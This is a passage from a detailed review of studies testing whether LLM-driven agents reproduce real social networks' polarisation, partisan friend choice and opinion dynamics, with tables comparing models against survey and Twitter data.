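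The density problem doesn't affect the Ukraine runs. The real network and all seven simulated ones had a density of 0.0026, yet five language models still overshot. Rounding could hide a density difference of up to 4%, which would move the chance score by about 2%, roughly the size of the average overshoot. But this would explain the overshoot only if the real network were at the top of the rounding range and the five simulated ones near the bottom, which is unlikely. The Ukraine runs are therefore the better evidence that agents exaggerate, though the exaggeration is slight.

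Even there, it isn't clear what the extra modularity represents. For a random network with this density and 1,000 users with directed ties, the formula gives 0.42, more than the real network's 0.37. This is probably because retweet networks have a few very popular accounts, which the formula doesn't account for. Salloum and colleagues found that such hubs slightly lower modularity in sparse random networks. Without a shuffled version of the real Ukraine network, we can't tell whether it was any more modular than chance, let alone whether an extra 0.01 reflects opinion.

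### The follow-up keeps the number of ties fixed

Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, removed the density problem by pairing every unfollow with a follow. They also added a third dataset, from Bluesky discussions of the 2024 US presidential election, where left-leaning opponents of Donald Trump dominated.

Each network had about 1,000 users, chosen so that each had a minimum number of ties to others in the group. At each step, one user read a feed and posted. With a fixed probability, the user then looked at its current contacts, unfollowed one, and followed one new account from a list of five. The prompts for these choices showed the user's posts and the other accounts' posts but didn't tell the agent to prefer people who agreed with it. The assumption that users sort by agreement is therefore weaker than in the 2025 study.

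Gu and colleagues report the mean absolute error for modularity, again from five runs per model:

| Simulation | Vaccines | Ukraine | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.0259 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 |
| Gemini | 0.0263 | 0.0231 | 0.0194 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.0272 | 0.0212 | 0.0191 |
| Mistral | 0.0278 | 0.0193 | 0.0238 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0291 | 0.0204 | 0.0165 |
| Equation-based model | 0.0643 | 0.0347 | 0.0264 |
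| Random choices | 0.1160 | 0.0301 | 0.0560 |

These figures omit the direction of the error, so they can't show whether agents exaggerate, but they do suggest how cautiously to read the 2025 averages. If an absolute error of 0.026 came entirely from variation between runs, the standard deviation would be about 0.033, and an average of five runs would be uncertain by about 0.04 either way. None of the language models' gaps in 2025 was that large. However, a constant bias of 0.026 with no variation would give the same absolute error, and so could a mix of bias and variation.

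Elsewhere, the paper contains some hints that the agents understated division over vaccines. Gu and colleagues drew the simulated and real vaccine networks side by side at the start, after 1,000 steps and after 2,000 steps. GPT-4o Mini reproduced two large clusters, but its communities moved closer together over time, while the real ones stayed clearly apart. Distances in a drawing depend partly on the layout, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the 2025 result, in which GPT-4o Mini's vaccine network had slightly low modularity and short paths.

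Modularity in the vaccine network also fell as the agents rewired, and faster when they rewired more often. A run that drew its lists of new accounts at random ended at 0.689. The paper doesn't give the real value for its own vaccine network, but if it was close to the earlier study's 0.7125, that run ended about 0.02 too low, which is similar to the absolute errors in the table.

### Agents against equations

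Both papers conclude that language models simulate these networks better than equations do. Their baseline is the model in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which applies the bounded-confidence rule to a short list of recent messages. In this model, a user also sometimes unfollows someone who posted or shared a message too far from the user's own opinion, and follows another user instead.

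If this model runs long enough, it normally leaves no ties between people who disagree. Real networks aren't that divided, so Sasahara and colleagues stopped it when its segregation matched that of a retweet network from the 2010 US midterm elections. The score after a fixed number of steps depends on how fast the settings make users change their opinions and unfollow others. In a network of 1,000 users, 2,000 steps give each user only about two turns. Neither of Gu and colleagues' papers describes tuning the influence weights to the data, so a closer fit might have improved the model's results.

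In 2025, the equation-based model underestimated division on vaccines and overestimated it on Ukraine by more than three times as much as any language model did. Five of the six language models produced more divided vaccine networks than the equation-based model, and all six produced less divided Ukraine networks. A researcher who used the equation-based model as the benchmark would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the agents in the two debates.

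In 2026 every language model had a lower modularity error than the equations on all three datasets. On the vaccine dataset the error was less than half as large. But on the Ukraine dataset the equations did worse than random choices, so doing better than them there shows little. On the Bluesky dataset the equations had a lower error than every language model on assortativity (0.0023, against 0.0063 to 0.0132) and on path length.

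The agents were also poor at predicting how individual users' opinions would change. Among users whose stance really changed, the language models gave the correct new label 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three labels. A network can evidently have about the right modularity even if its members behave quite differently from the people they represent.

Sasahara and colleagues were more careful than Gu and colleagues about what they compared. They counted each simulated repost as a retweet and built a simulated retweet network with as many ties as the real one. Gu and colleagues started from retweets but then asked agents whom to follow and unfollow. People can retweet someone once without following them, so part of the remaining error may come from comparing two kinds of tie.

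### Who appears on the list of new accounts

Modularity fell with more rewiring, whereas Sasahara and colleagues found that rewiring separates people. The random lists probably explain part of the drop. Suppose the vaccine network has ten equal communities and a modularity of 0.71. About 81% of its ties then fall inside communities (0.71 plus the 0.10 expected by chance), but a list of five random accounts has only a 41% chance of including anyone from the agent's own community. An agent that drops ties at random will therefore weaken the communities, even if it always follows someone from its own community when it can.

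Agents could still divide the network by consistently dropping ties to the other side, as the simulated users in Sasahara and colleagues' model do. That model separates people even when new contacts are random, because users drop only ties to people who disagree with them. Gu and colleagues' agents apparently dropped such ties too rarely to have this effect. When asked for reasons, they often said they had unfollowed someone because the posts were repetitive or uninformative. These explanations may not give the true causes of the agents' choices, but they are consistent with the result.

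Modularity could also have fallen because rewiring broke up communities based on language or country, even while sorting people more strongly by opinion. However, Gu and colleagues state that assortativity, which they define by opinion, showed the same decline in polarisation.

They then tested five ways of choosing the list in the vaccine network:

| Accounts on the list | Final modularity | Clustering |
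|---|---|---|
| Users with the most similar posts | 0.745 | 0.0670 |
| Friends of friends | 0.711 | 0.0557 |
| Users with the least similar posts | 0.694 | 0.0374 |
| Random users | 0.689 | 0.0287 |
| Users furthest away in the network | 0.679 | 0.0288 |

The range, 0.066, is almost four times Gemma's overshoot in 2025. If the real value was near 0.71, the same simulation could exaggerate, match or understate division, depending on which accounts the designer showed the agents. Real platforms recommend friends of friends and similar accounts much more than random strangers, so the random list is a poor copy of what users saw and probably biases the result towards too little division.

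The lists affected opinions and ties differently. The friends-of-friends list produced the largest increase in what Gu and colleagues call stance polarisation, while the similar-posts list produced the highest modularity. Stance polarisation is the gap between the share of posts in favour of vaccines and the share against. It equals 0 when the two sides are evenly matched and 1 when everyone agrees, so it measures how dominant one side is. A network that split from near-consensus into two equal camps would score as less polarised.

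The choice of model seems to have mattered less than these settings. Gu and colleagues gave all five models the same rewiring prompts in the same order. Any two models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58% to 74% of cases and on whom to follow in roughly half, but they matched on both choices only about 30% of the time. Yet their modularity errors on vaccines were all between 0.026 and 0.029. Since the models made different choices but had similar errors, much of the error probably came from what they shared, including the starting ties, the random lists and the rate of rewiring.

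Real users also saw news, which most of the simulated ones did not. In a separate vaccine experiment, Gu and colleagues inserted a fictional news story into agents' feeds for 1,000 steps. A story about the vaccine's success lowered modularity by 0.0034, and one about deaths and side effects lowered it by 0.0055. These effects are small, but the second is about as large as GPT-4o Mini's overshoot on Ukraine. An ordinary week of news could therefore explain some of the gaps between agents and users.

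### How often agents rewire

The language model chooses whom an agent follows, but the researchers set the probability that the agent reconsiders its ties at all. Gu and colleagues chose this probability by comparing simulations with the real networks, and the best matches came at 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine. Because they fitted the probability to the data, a close match is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic.

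They use the probability to represent platform policy, with high values standing for strong efforts to mix users. In their vaccine runs, more rewiring brought more mixing. But a platform that suggested only people with similar posts might get the opposite result, because each extra swap would give users another chance to connect with their own side.

The fitted values also imply that some networks changed little. Over 2,000 steps, they correspond to about 60 swapped ties on Bluesky, 400 on vaccines and 1,000 on Ukraine, each among roughly 1,000 users. Most Bluesky users would have finished with the same ties they started with. McDiarmid and Skerman show that removing a share of ties changes modularity by less than twice that share, and the same limit applies to adding them back elsewhere. If the Bluesky network had 6,000 ties, 60 swaps could therefore change its modularity by at most 0.04,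 and would usually change it by much less.

Agents that build a network from scratch have no real users' ties to keep its modularity close to the human value. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) reports that networks built by GPT-4.1-mini had a modularity of 0.50, compared with 0.38 in real ones. That gap is about seven times Gemma's overshoot on vaccines. Part of the accuracy in Gu and colleagues' studies must therefore come from the real users who made the original ties. Neither of those studies reports a score for an unchanged copy of the starting network, which on Bluesky might have been closer to the real network than any agent's network was.

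## Do agents choose friends of their own party more often than people do?

With most of the models researchers have tried, agents that start from an empty network choose friends from their own party more often than people do. Chang and colleagues provided the first direct evidence in 2024. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compared individual personas with the survey respondents they were based on. Three of the five models tested separated the parties too strongly, while the other two made a different mistake.

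### Fifty personas and three prompts

Chang and colleagues drew 50 personas from US population statistics, each with a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and party. The sample had 26 Republicans, 24 Democrats and no independents, so every tie either stayed within a party or crossed between the two. They asked a language model for friendships in three ways:

- The *global* prompt shows the model all 50 personas at once and asks for a list of friendship pairs.
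- The *local* prompt assigns the model one persona, lists the other 49 and asks which of them it will become friends with. The program repeats this for every persona and records a tie if either one picks the other.
- The *sequential* prompt works like the local one but also shows the friends each candidate already has.

They generated 30 networks per prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared them with eight real friendship networks, including groups of physicians, students and prisoners. The networks from the global prompt had far too few ties and split into disconnected groups. Those from the other two prompts were close to the real networks in density, clustering and connectivity, so they are the fairer test of political choices.

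The real friendship networks had no party labels, so Chang and colleagues used published figures for the political comparison, mainly from Halberstam and Knight's study of Twitter users who followed politicians. The last row of the table uses Garimella and Weber's Twitter data.

| Measure | Local prompt | Sequential prompt | Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group ratio | 0.180 | 0.340 | 0.528 |
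| Same-group ratio | 1.851 | 1.685 | 1.404 |
| Isolation index | 0.729 | 0.530 | 0.403 |
| Lopsidedness of contacts (0 to 1) | 0.639 | 0.515 | 0.33–0.42 |

The agents are more divided by party than people are in every row. If these 50 personas had paired up at random, about 51% of their ties would have crossed party lines. Only 9% did under the local prompt and 17% under the sequential one. Twitter users had 0.528 times as many cross-party ties as random pairing would produce, which would be 27% for these personas.

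The same-group ratios are not directly comparable, because they depend on the sizes of the parties and conservatives made up 64% of the Twitter users. In a population split as evenly as the personas, the Twitter cross-group ratio would correspond to a same-group ratio of 1.49, which is closer to the agents' values than 1.404 is. For the sequential prompt, the isolation index is weak evidence, because its gap of 0.13 is no larger than the difference between the values that alternative formulas give for Halberstam and Knight's own figure.

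The cross-group ratio avoids both problems. On this measure, the gaps are large compared with the standard errors of about 0.02, even though the Twitter users were an unusually partisan group.

Chang and colleagues ran the sequential prompt ten times with each of five other models, and all of them sorted more strongly by party than GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, no ties crossed party lines, and the networks often split into separate Republican and Democratic halves. These two models had also picked too many friends, but telling them how many to choose didn't reconnect the halves.

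### Do agents really choose by party?

Party is correlated with race, religion and gender in the United States, so agents that chose friends by religion alone would still end up with too many friends from their own party. Chang and colleagues ran several checks for this effect.

First, they shuffled the traits among the personas, which kept the number of people in each group the same but broke the links between traits. Party remained by far the strongest basis for friendship. It was also the strongest basis when they showed the model only one trait at a time, or party with one other trait.

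They also asked the model for a short reason for each choice and had GPT-4o classify the reasons. Party came up in 86.7% of them, compared with 43.0% for religion, 21.8% for age, 12.1% for race or ethnicity and 7.3% for gender. The shuffling test, which doesn't rely on the model's own explanations, produced the same result.

Perhaps the agents relied on party because they knew so little else about each other. To test this, Chang and colleagues had the language model write a few interests for each persona. Party sorting became slightly stronger. The interests themselves turned out to be political stereotypes:

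| Interest | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social justice | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| Progressive policies | 18.6% | 0% |
| Conservative politics | 0% | 41.6% |
| Church activities | 13.2% | 32.1% |
| Gardening | 16.4% | 23.2% |

When Chang and colleagues removed the demographic traits and left only the interests, agents sorted less strongly on every trait, but still most strongly by party. An interest such as "social justice" effectively tells an agent the person's party. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can't make party matter less by inventing details. It doesn't show how real people's interests would affect sorting, since a real Democrat may well care more about fishing than about social justice.

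### Too little sorting by race and religion

The same agents seem to sort too little by race and religion. Chang and colleagues collected cross-group ratios from earlier research on MySpace and on the people Americans confide in. Lower values mean stronger sorting:

| Trait | Agents, sequential prompt | US confidants, 2004 | MySpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Religion | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
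| Gender | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

Confidants are closer than most friends, so the middle column is a demanding benchmark. But the agents also sort less by race and religion than MySpace users did. A study that used this network would therefore underestimate racial segregation and overestimate partisan segregation.

Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught models to avoid using race and religion to choose friends, but models don't always avoid religion. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, GPT-4.1 models strongly favoured friends of their own religion when the prompt was in Hindi, with a same-group ratio of up to 1.74.

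Another likely cause is that the prompt removes the obstacles that keep real groups apart. People mostly befriend those they meet, and neighbourhoods, schools and churches limit whom they meet. An agent can pick anyone on the list with equal ease, which should weaken sorting on every trait, including party. Since agents still choose more same-party friends than people do, their preference for their own party must be strong enough to outweigh the missing segregation.

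### Matching each persona to a survey respondent

Chang and colleagues could only compare totals, because their invented personas had no real friends to check against. Tonin and colleagues built personas from 100 respondents to the ANES's *2020-2022 Social Media Study* (2023), a US election survey with a nationally representative online panel. Each persona had the respondent's age, gender, race, education, state, religion and 2020 vote. The sample contained 43 Democratic voters, 34 Republican voters, 3 independents and 20 people who hadn't voted.

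The survey also asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats, and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 ("none of them") to 5 ("all of them"). Tonin and colleagues could therefore compare each agent's chosen friends with the answers of the person it represented.

They tested five models that run on local hardware and varied the number of candidates per prompt (1, 5, 10, 25 or 50), where the vote appeared in the persona, and the randomness of the output. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 1,000 runs.

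Tonin and colleagues built two networks from each run. The nomination network contains every choice an agent made, while the reciprocal network contains only pairs who chose each other. Requiring mutual choice can lower the share of ties that cross party lines. Suppose the parties are equally large, and each agent independently picks half the candidates from its own party and a fifth of those from the other. Then 29% of nominations cross party lines, but only 14% of reciprocal ties do. If one side's choice is enough to make a tie, as in Chang and colleagues' networks, the share is 32%. Tonin and colleagues found clearer separation in the reciprocal networks for all five models. They used the nomination networks for the comparison with the survey.

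Both Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave agents too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest errors, more than a point on the five-point scale for both own-party and other-party friends. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mainly gave both Republican and Democratic agents too few Republican friends.

A Republican agent with too few Republican friends is less isolated than the real respondent, so the second pattern isn't an echo chamber. Averaging the errors of all five models would partly cancel out the two patterns among Republicans, and the average agent would look more accurate than most of the models are.

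### How the scoring affects the result

To compare the agents' friendships with people's survey answers, Tonin and colleagues converted each agent's share of same-party friends to a five-point scale, where a share of up to 20% counts as 1 and a share above 80% counts as 5. This conversion probably makes the agents look more separated by party than they are.

An agent with nine Democratic friends and one Republican friend scores 5 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans. A person with the same ten friends would probably answer 4 and 2, because "all of them" and "none of them" are both false. The comparison would then show an error of one point in each direction, even though the friends are identical. *Why partisans feel hated* describes a similar question whose endpoints, "none or almost none" and "all or nearly all", would fit the fifths better.

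The scoring may also explain some of the missing Republicans. Tonin and colleagues include friends who belong to neither party when they calculate each party's share. If this includes non-voters, an agent that picked friends at random would have about 43% Democrats and 34% Republicans among its friends. These shares fall into categories 3 and 2, so a difference of nine percentage points becomes a whole point on the scale. Real respondents can think of a friend as a Republican even if the friend didn't vote, whereas the agents' friends are classified only by their vote.

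Neither problem explains why the models differ, because all five were given the same personas and scored the same way. The evidence that Llama 3.1 70B separates the parties more than Mistral 7B does is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular gap between Llama and people.

### Realistic networks with the wrong friends

Tonin and colleagues also checked whether the reciprocal networks looked like real friendship networks. They used 57 real networks to find the normal range for five properties: the average number of friends, clustering, path length, modularity, and the share of people in the largest connected part. Of the 1,000 simulated networks, 332 fell within all five ranges.

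| Model | Networks within all five ranges | Main error in agents' friends |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | Too few Republicans |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | Parties too separate |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Parties too separate |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.5% | Parties too separate |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | Too few Republicans |

Whether a network passed is little evidence about its politics, because none of the five properties involves party. Every network with a realistic number of friends also passed the other four checks, so in practice the test only measured whether agents had picked about the right number of friends. The pass rate was 80% when agents chose from lists of 50 candidates and 2% when they judged one candidate at a time.

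Yet for several models, when agents judged one candidate at a time, the political mix of their friends came closer to the survey answers. This doesn't mean their preferences were more realistic. Mistral 7B, for example, accepted nearly everyone under that prompt. An agent that befriends everyone has the same political mix of friends as the whole sample, so it will look moderate whatever its preferences.

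Assortativity does take party into account, but it is a single number for the whole network, so it can miss differences in how cross-party friendships are spread among people. For example, suppose there are four Democrats and four Republicans, and everyone is friends with everyone else in their own party. In network A, each person also has one friend in the other party. In network B, two Democrats and two Republicans each have two friends in the other party, and the remaining four people have none.

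| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 16 | 16 |
| Cross-party ties | 4 | 4 |
| Assortativity by party | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People with no friend in the other party | 0 | 4 |
| Friends from own party | 75% for everyone | 100% for four people, 60% for the other four |

Networks A and B also have the same cross-group ratio and density. But half the people in B are in a perfect echo chamber, with no friends from the other party, and nobody in A is. A remedy that relies on friends passing on posts from the other side would directly reach everyone in A but only half the people in B.

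Averaging the signed individual errors doesn't solve the problem either, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If A is the real network and B is the simulation, four people's own-party shares are 25 points too high and four are 15 points too low. The average signed error is only +5 points, while the average absolute error is 20.

A second run could produce network B again, but with the two halves of each party swapped. All the totals and the spread of individual shares would stay the same, but each person's own-party share would change by 40 points.

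Tonin and colleagues found differences like these when they compared pairs of simulated networks from the same model whose assortativity differed by less than 0.02. The same persona's score for Democratic or Republican friends still differed between the two networks, in some cases by a full point on average. Qwen2.5 7B showed several differences of about that size, even among networks that had passed all five structural checks.

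Some of this variation is chance, because an agent with eight friends changes its share of same-party friends by 12.5 points when it replaces one of them with someone from another party. Consistent results can also be inaccurate, as with Llama 3.1 70B, which gave Democrats and Republicans fairly consistent shares of same-party friends from one network to the next but was the model furthest from the survey. When nearly all of an agent's friends belong to its own party, that share has little room to vary.

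Whether these individual errors matter depends on what the simulation is for. A researcher studying how fast a rumour crosses party lines may only need the right number of cross-party ties and a realistic spread of them. But testing whether isolated older Republicans respond to a remedy requires a simulation in which the right people are isolated.

The errors also varied between social groups. All five models gave too few Democratic friends to Hispanic agents and to agents with at least a bachelor's degree, and too few Republican friends to agents aged 75 or over. These group results are less certain than the 1,000 runs suggest, because every run used the same 100 personas, of whom only 12 were Hispanic and 7 were 75 or over.

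### Do people know how their friends vote?

The survey answers are only estimates, and people tend to overestimate how much their friends agree with them. In *Real and perceived attitude agreement in social networks*, Goel, Mason and Watts (2010) asked Facebook users for their own political attitudes and their guesses about their friends' attitudes, and found that friends disagreed more than they thought. *What Your Friends Don't Know About You*, Goel's (2010) summary of the work, reports that friends who disagreed on an issue were unaware of it about 60% of the time.

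One reason is that Americans hide their political views specifically from those who disagree with them, as Cowan and Baldassarri (2018) found in *It could turn ugly*. In Echelon Insights' *April 2022 Omnibus Release Politics and Social Connection* (2022), a poll of 1,001 voters, more than one in five were unsure how many of their close friends belonged to a different party.

Party is easier to guess than a view on a particular issue, so the error for party may be smaller than Goel's 60% suggests. Respondents probably miss some friends from the other party. If so, their real circles are more mixed than they report, and the Llama models exaggerate separation by more than the comparison shows. The scoring problem has the opposite effect and makes the exaggeration look too large. Nobody has measured both effects on the same data, so it isn't clear which is bigger.

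The survey question also covers family, whom people mostly don't choose. Gentzkow and Shapiro's figures show less political separation within families than among trusted people. Agents that choose only friends should therefore show slightly more separation than the survey does, even if they choose friends exactly as people do.

### Asking agents about people they haven't met

Both studies compare agents' hypothetical choices with people's real relationships. The agent reads a line describing a person's traits and says whether it would be friends with them. Real friends have usually met, and they may have liked each other before they discussed politics. If people would also favour their own party when given only these descriptions, part of the exaggeration comes from the question rather than the language model.

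Some evidence suggests that agents would choose friends of their own party more often than people do. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues created Twitter accounts that identified as Democratic or Republican and had them follow 842 randomly assigned users. Users were much more likely to follow back an account from their own party. Mosleh told MIT News that shared partisanship was the only thing users thought they knew about these accounts, so the users were in a similar position to an agent with a short list of traits.

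A later experiment, reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, again found a preference for one's own party. Users were about five percentage points less likely to follow back an account from the other party, and Democrats and Republicans were equally selective. But following an account takes little effort, and users weren't choosing from a list of accounts, so we can't tell from these results how often people would choose a friend from the other party.

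The cleanest test would have people and agents choose friends from the same list of candidates. Papachristou and Yuan (2025) came close in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*. They asked 100 people to imagine choosing a friend at college from three candidates, and gave the same choices to five language models. The descriptions gave each candidate's similarity to the chooser, number of friends and number of friends in common. These criteria had the same order of importance for people and models, and the two groups' estimated choice probabilities were usually close. But similarity was an abstract score that didn't mention party, so the study can't show whether models overvalue party.

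The models' decisions were much more consistent with each other than people's were, which suggests one way that exaggeration could arise. Suppose 60% of people would choose a potential friend from their own party over an otherwise equal one from the other party. A model that always gives the most common human answer would choose its own party every time. Each choice would match the majority's, but the network would have no cross-party ties, like the networks that GPT-4o produced.

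Papachristou and Yuan also found that agents favour others who share almost any trait listed in their personas. In a separate experiment, the personas had only a location, a hobby, a favourite colour and sometimes a lucky number. Agents favoured others with the same favourite colour about as strongly as those with the same hobby, and slightly favoured those with the same lucky number. Listing traits seems to prompt agents to match them. That can't fully explain the effect of party, which dominated in Chang and colleagues' experiments even when the personas included four other traits.

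### Newer models

Both main studies used old models. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and others from that period, and Tonin and colleagues used five models, all from 2024. Larger models were generally no more realistic in these studies. Llama 3.1 70B separated the parties more than Llama 3.1 8B in both studies, and Qwen2.5 72B separated them more than Qwen2.5 7B.

Agents running on GPT-4.1, released in 2025, favoured their own party less strongly than those running on GPT-4o. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* repeated Chang and colleagues' experiment with three sizes of GPT-4.1, again using 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats. Party was usually the strongest basis for friendship, except under the global prompt, where age came first. Across four languages and four prompts, the same-group ratio for party ranged from 1.57 to 1.79. With this party balance, these figures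 correspond to cross-group ratios of 0.45 down to 0.24. All are below the Twitter users' 0.528, though the highest is fairly close, and none is near GPT-4o's zero. The study ran each condition only twice for each model.

No published study appears to have tested whether agents running on a model released in 2026 choose friends by party. The closest is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026). Its fifty agents, mainly running on Qwen3.5, never saw a list of potential friends. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats with whomever they liked. Alisch and colleagues ran the simulation ten times and counted which agents kept talking to each other.

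The agents showed no preference for others from their own region, and pairs with similar personalities were only slightly more likely to be in contact. Pairs were more likely to last when both agents had expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits in their first exchange. Alisch and colleagues argue that agents choose by label when they are given a list of labelled candidates, but respond to what the other agent says when they meet through conversation.

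If that is right, the party sorting in the other studies would be much weaker in a simulation where agents discover each other through posts. But the main results don't include party, and region and personality are poor substitutes for it. Agents chatting about their day have little reason to choose friends by region, while agents arguing about abortion or gun control reveal their side in almost every post.

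## Do agents' opinions drift apart or converge?

Choosing too many friends from one's own party exaggerates polarisation, but errors in agents' opinions often understate it. In most of the studies below, agents' opinions ended up closer together than they started. In the largest comparison with matched groups of people, the agents also converged more than the people did. But some agent populations split into opposed camps, and agents running on one model hardly changed their opinions.

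### Early models converged on their own view

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave each of ten GPT-3.5 agents a persona and an opinion about a claim, such as that global warming is a conspiracy. The starting opinions were spread evenly from -2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted. The study covered 15 topics, all with a known answer.

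The standard deviation of the agents' opinions started at 1.49. When the claim was false, the standard deviation fell to 0.60 and the average opinion fell to -1.33, so the agents had mostly come to reject the claim. When the claim was true, the standard deviation fell to 0.66 and the average opinion rose to 0.52. Even a group whose agents all strongly believed at first that global warming was a hoax ended up rejecting the idea.

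Much of this had little to do with persuasion. In a control condition, each agent gave its opinion ten times without interacting with the others, and the answers still drifted towards the truth.

Chuang and colleagues then told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs. The final standard deviation of opinions was 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Both figures are close to the starting value of 1.49, although the researchers describe the result as fragmentation. The instruction mostly kept the agents from converging and did little to drive them further apart.

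Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found a similar drift on political questions. Republican and Democratic agents, mostly running on GPT-3.5, debated climate change, racism, gun violence and illegal immigration, and regularly rated each problem's seriousness from 0 to 10. A third agent, whose persona was just "You are an American", represented the model's own leaning.

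The partisans moved towards this third agent's position, even in debates it didn't join. It leaned Democratic on every topic except immigration, so Republicans usually shifted more. Republicans also became more moderate when they debated other Republicans. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in England, where discussion among like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters increased polarisation.

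They tested whether the model's leaning caused the drift by retraining another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican. Its rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. The debating agents kept their personas, but their opinions shifted in the same direction as the model's. This is strong evidence that the model's leaning caused the drift, because only the model had changed.

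### Newer models still converge

Neither early study had matched human groups. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected discussions from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four, on 107 topics such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants privately rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 6, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then rated it again. Agents running on seven language models then replayed the discussions. Each agent received one participant's demographic details, initial opinion and first post.

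The agents' opinions converged much more than the people's did, so the signed error for opinion polarisation is negative. The discussions lasted half an hour and took place between strangers who hadn't chosen each other, so the result is about persuasion and can't show whether agents would form echo chambers.

Training models on the human messages can reduce the excess convergence. When Chuang and colleagues did this with three small models, including the recent Qwen3.5-4B, convergence came closer to the human level, even on topics left out of the training. The agents still differed from people in how they changed their opinions.

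Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured what moves agents' opinions. They had 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control on a fixed network, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. They scored each post from -1 to 1 and fitted an equation to the results. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, it was roughly:

next opinion = 0.669 × current opinion + 0.004 × neighbours' average + 0.038 × starting opinion + 0.289 × 0.851

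The last term pulls every agent towards 0.851, an opinion that depends on the model and topic but not on the agent. Under this equation, two agents who start at -1 and +1 and have only each other as neighbours settle at about 0.64 and 0.87. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.23, although they hardly influence each other.

Including this pull reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on agents' starting opinions never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely improved the predictions.

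Social influence varied by model and topic. With Llama 3.1, the neighbours' weight was at most 0.04. With Gemma 3 on gun control it was 0.16, about the same as the weight of the shared pull (0.17).

The pull mainly explains where the average opinion goes. Adding it to the equation hardly improved predictions of the variance, so the equation is less reliable for predicting how much disagreement remains. Probine and colleagues also caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts or the way they scored posts.

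### A simulated Italian election

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, simulated a whole platform with 100 agents based on Twitter data from Italy's 2022 general election. Each agent had a political coalition, an activity level and a toxicity level drawn from real users. Each agent started with its coalition's positions on civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and citizens' income, a benefit for people in poverty.

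Composta and colleagues tested eight combinations of model, starting network and feed, running each ten times for 21 simulated days. The agents ran on versions of Llama 2 70B or Llama 3.2 3B without safety filters. The network began either with no ties or with every agent connected to every other. The feed showed either random posts or mainly popular recent posts from followed accounts. At the end of each day, active agents updated their opinions on the topics they had discussed.

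Agents' opinions generally moved towards neutral, whatever the model, starting network or feed. But in one set of runs, agents from the centrist Third Pole moved to full support for civil rights, while the other coalitions did not change their positions.

Opinions also drifted towards neutral in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, run on the same networks, though more gradually, so the agents' drift is weak evidence about language models in particular. The study compared the agents' opinions only with that model's output, not with changes in real users' opinions, and therefore can't show whether the agents understated polarisation.

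Composta and colleagues report that toxicity varied less among agents than among real users. In one set of runs, however, the agents exaggerated the differences between coalitions. Toxicity scores for replies between each pair of coalitions ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 among real users and from 0.14 to 0.46 among agents. The agents' scores were lower than the real users' for every pair, and were highest in replies from the Right.

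They also tested whether agents replied to the same coalitions as real users did. For each run, they correlated the simulated and real shares of replies, once for replies within each coalition and once for replies between coalitions. They repeated both tests for toxicity.

| Test | Correlations that were not significant |
|---|---|
| Replies within coalitions | 91% |
| Replies between coalitions | 66% |
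| Toxicity within coalitions | 98% |
| Toxicity between coalitions | 97% |

The tests within coalitions had little chance of reaching significance. With only four coalitions, each correlation was based on four values and had to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The median correlation for the smaller model with the feed based on followed accounts was 0.85, below that threshold. The tests between coalitions used twelve values, which lowers the threshold to 0.58, but the median correlations for replies were only 0.17 to 0.40.

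A correlation also can't show whether agents are too divided or not divided enough. It would be perfect if every coalition's agents replied to their own side exactly half as often as real users did. The shares themselves are more informative. These come from the runs with Llama 3.2, an empty starting network and a random feed:

| Replies from | To own coalition: agents | To own coalition: real users | To the Right: agents | To the Right: real users |
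|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-Left | 23% | 35% | 35% | 22% |
| Five Star Movement | 11% | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| Third Pole | 29% | 34% | 28% | 18% |
| Right | 31% | 37% | 31% | 37% |

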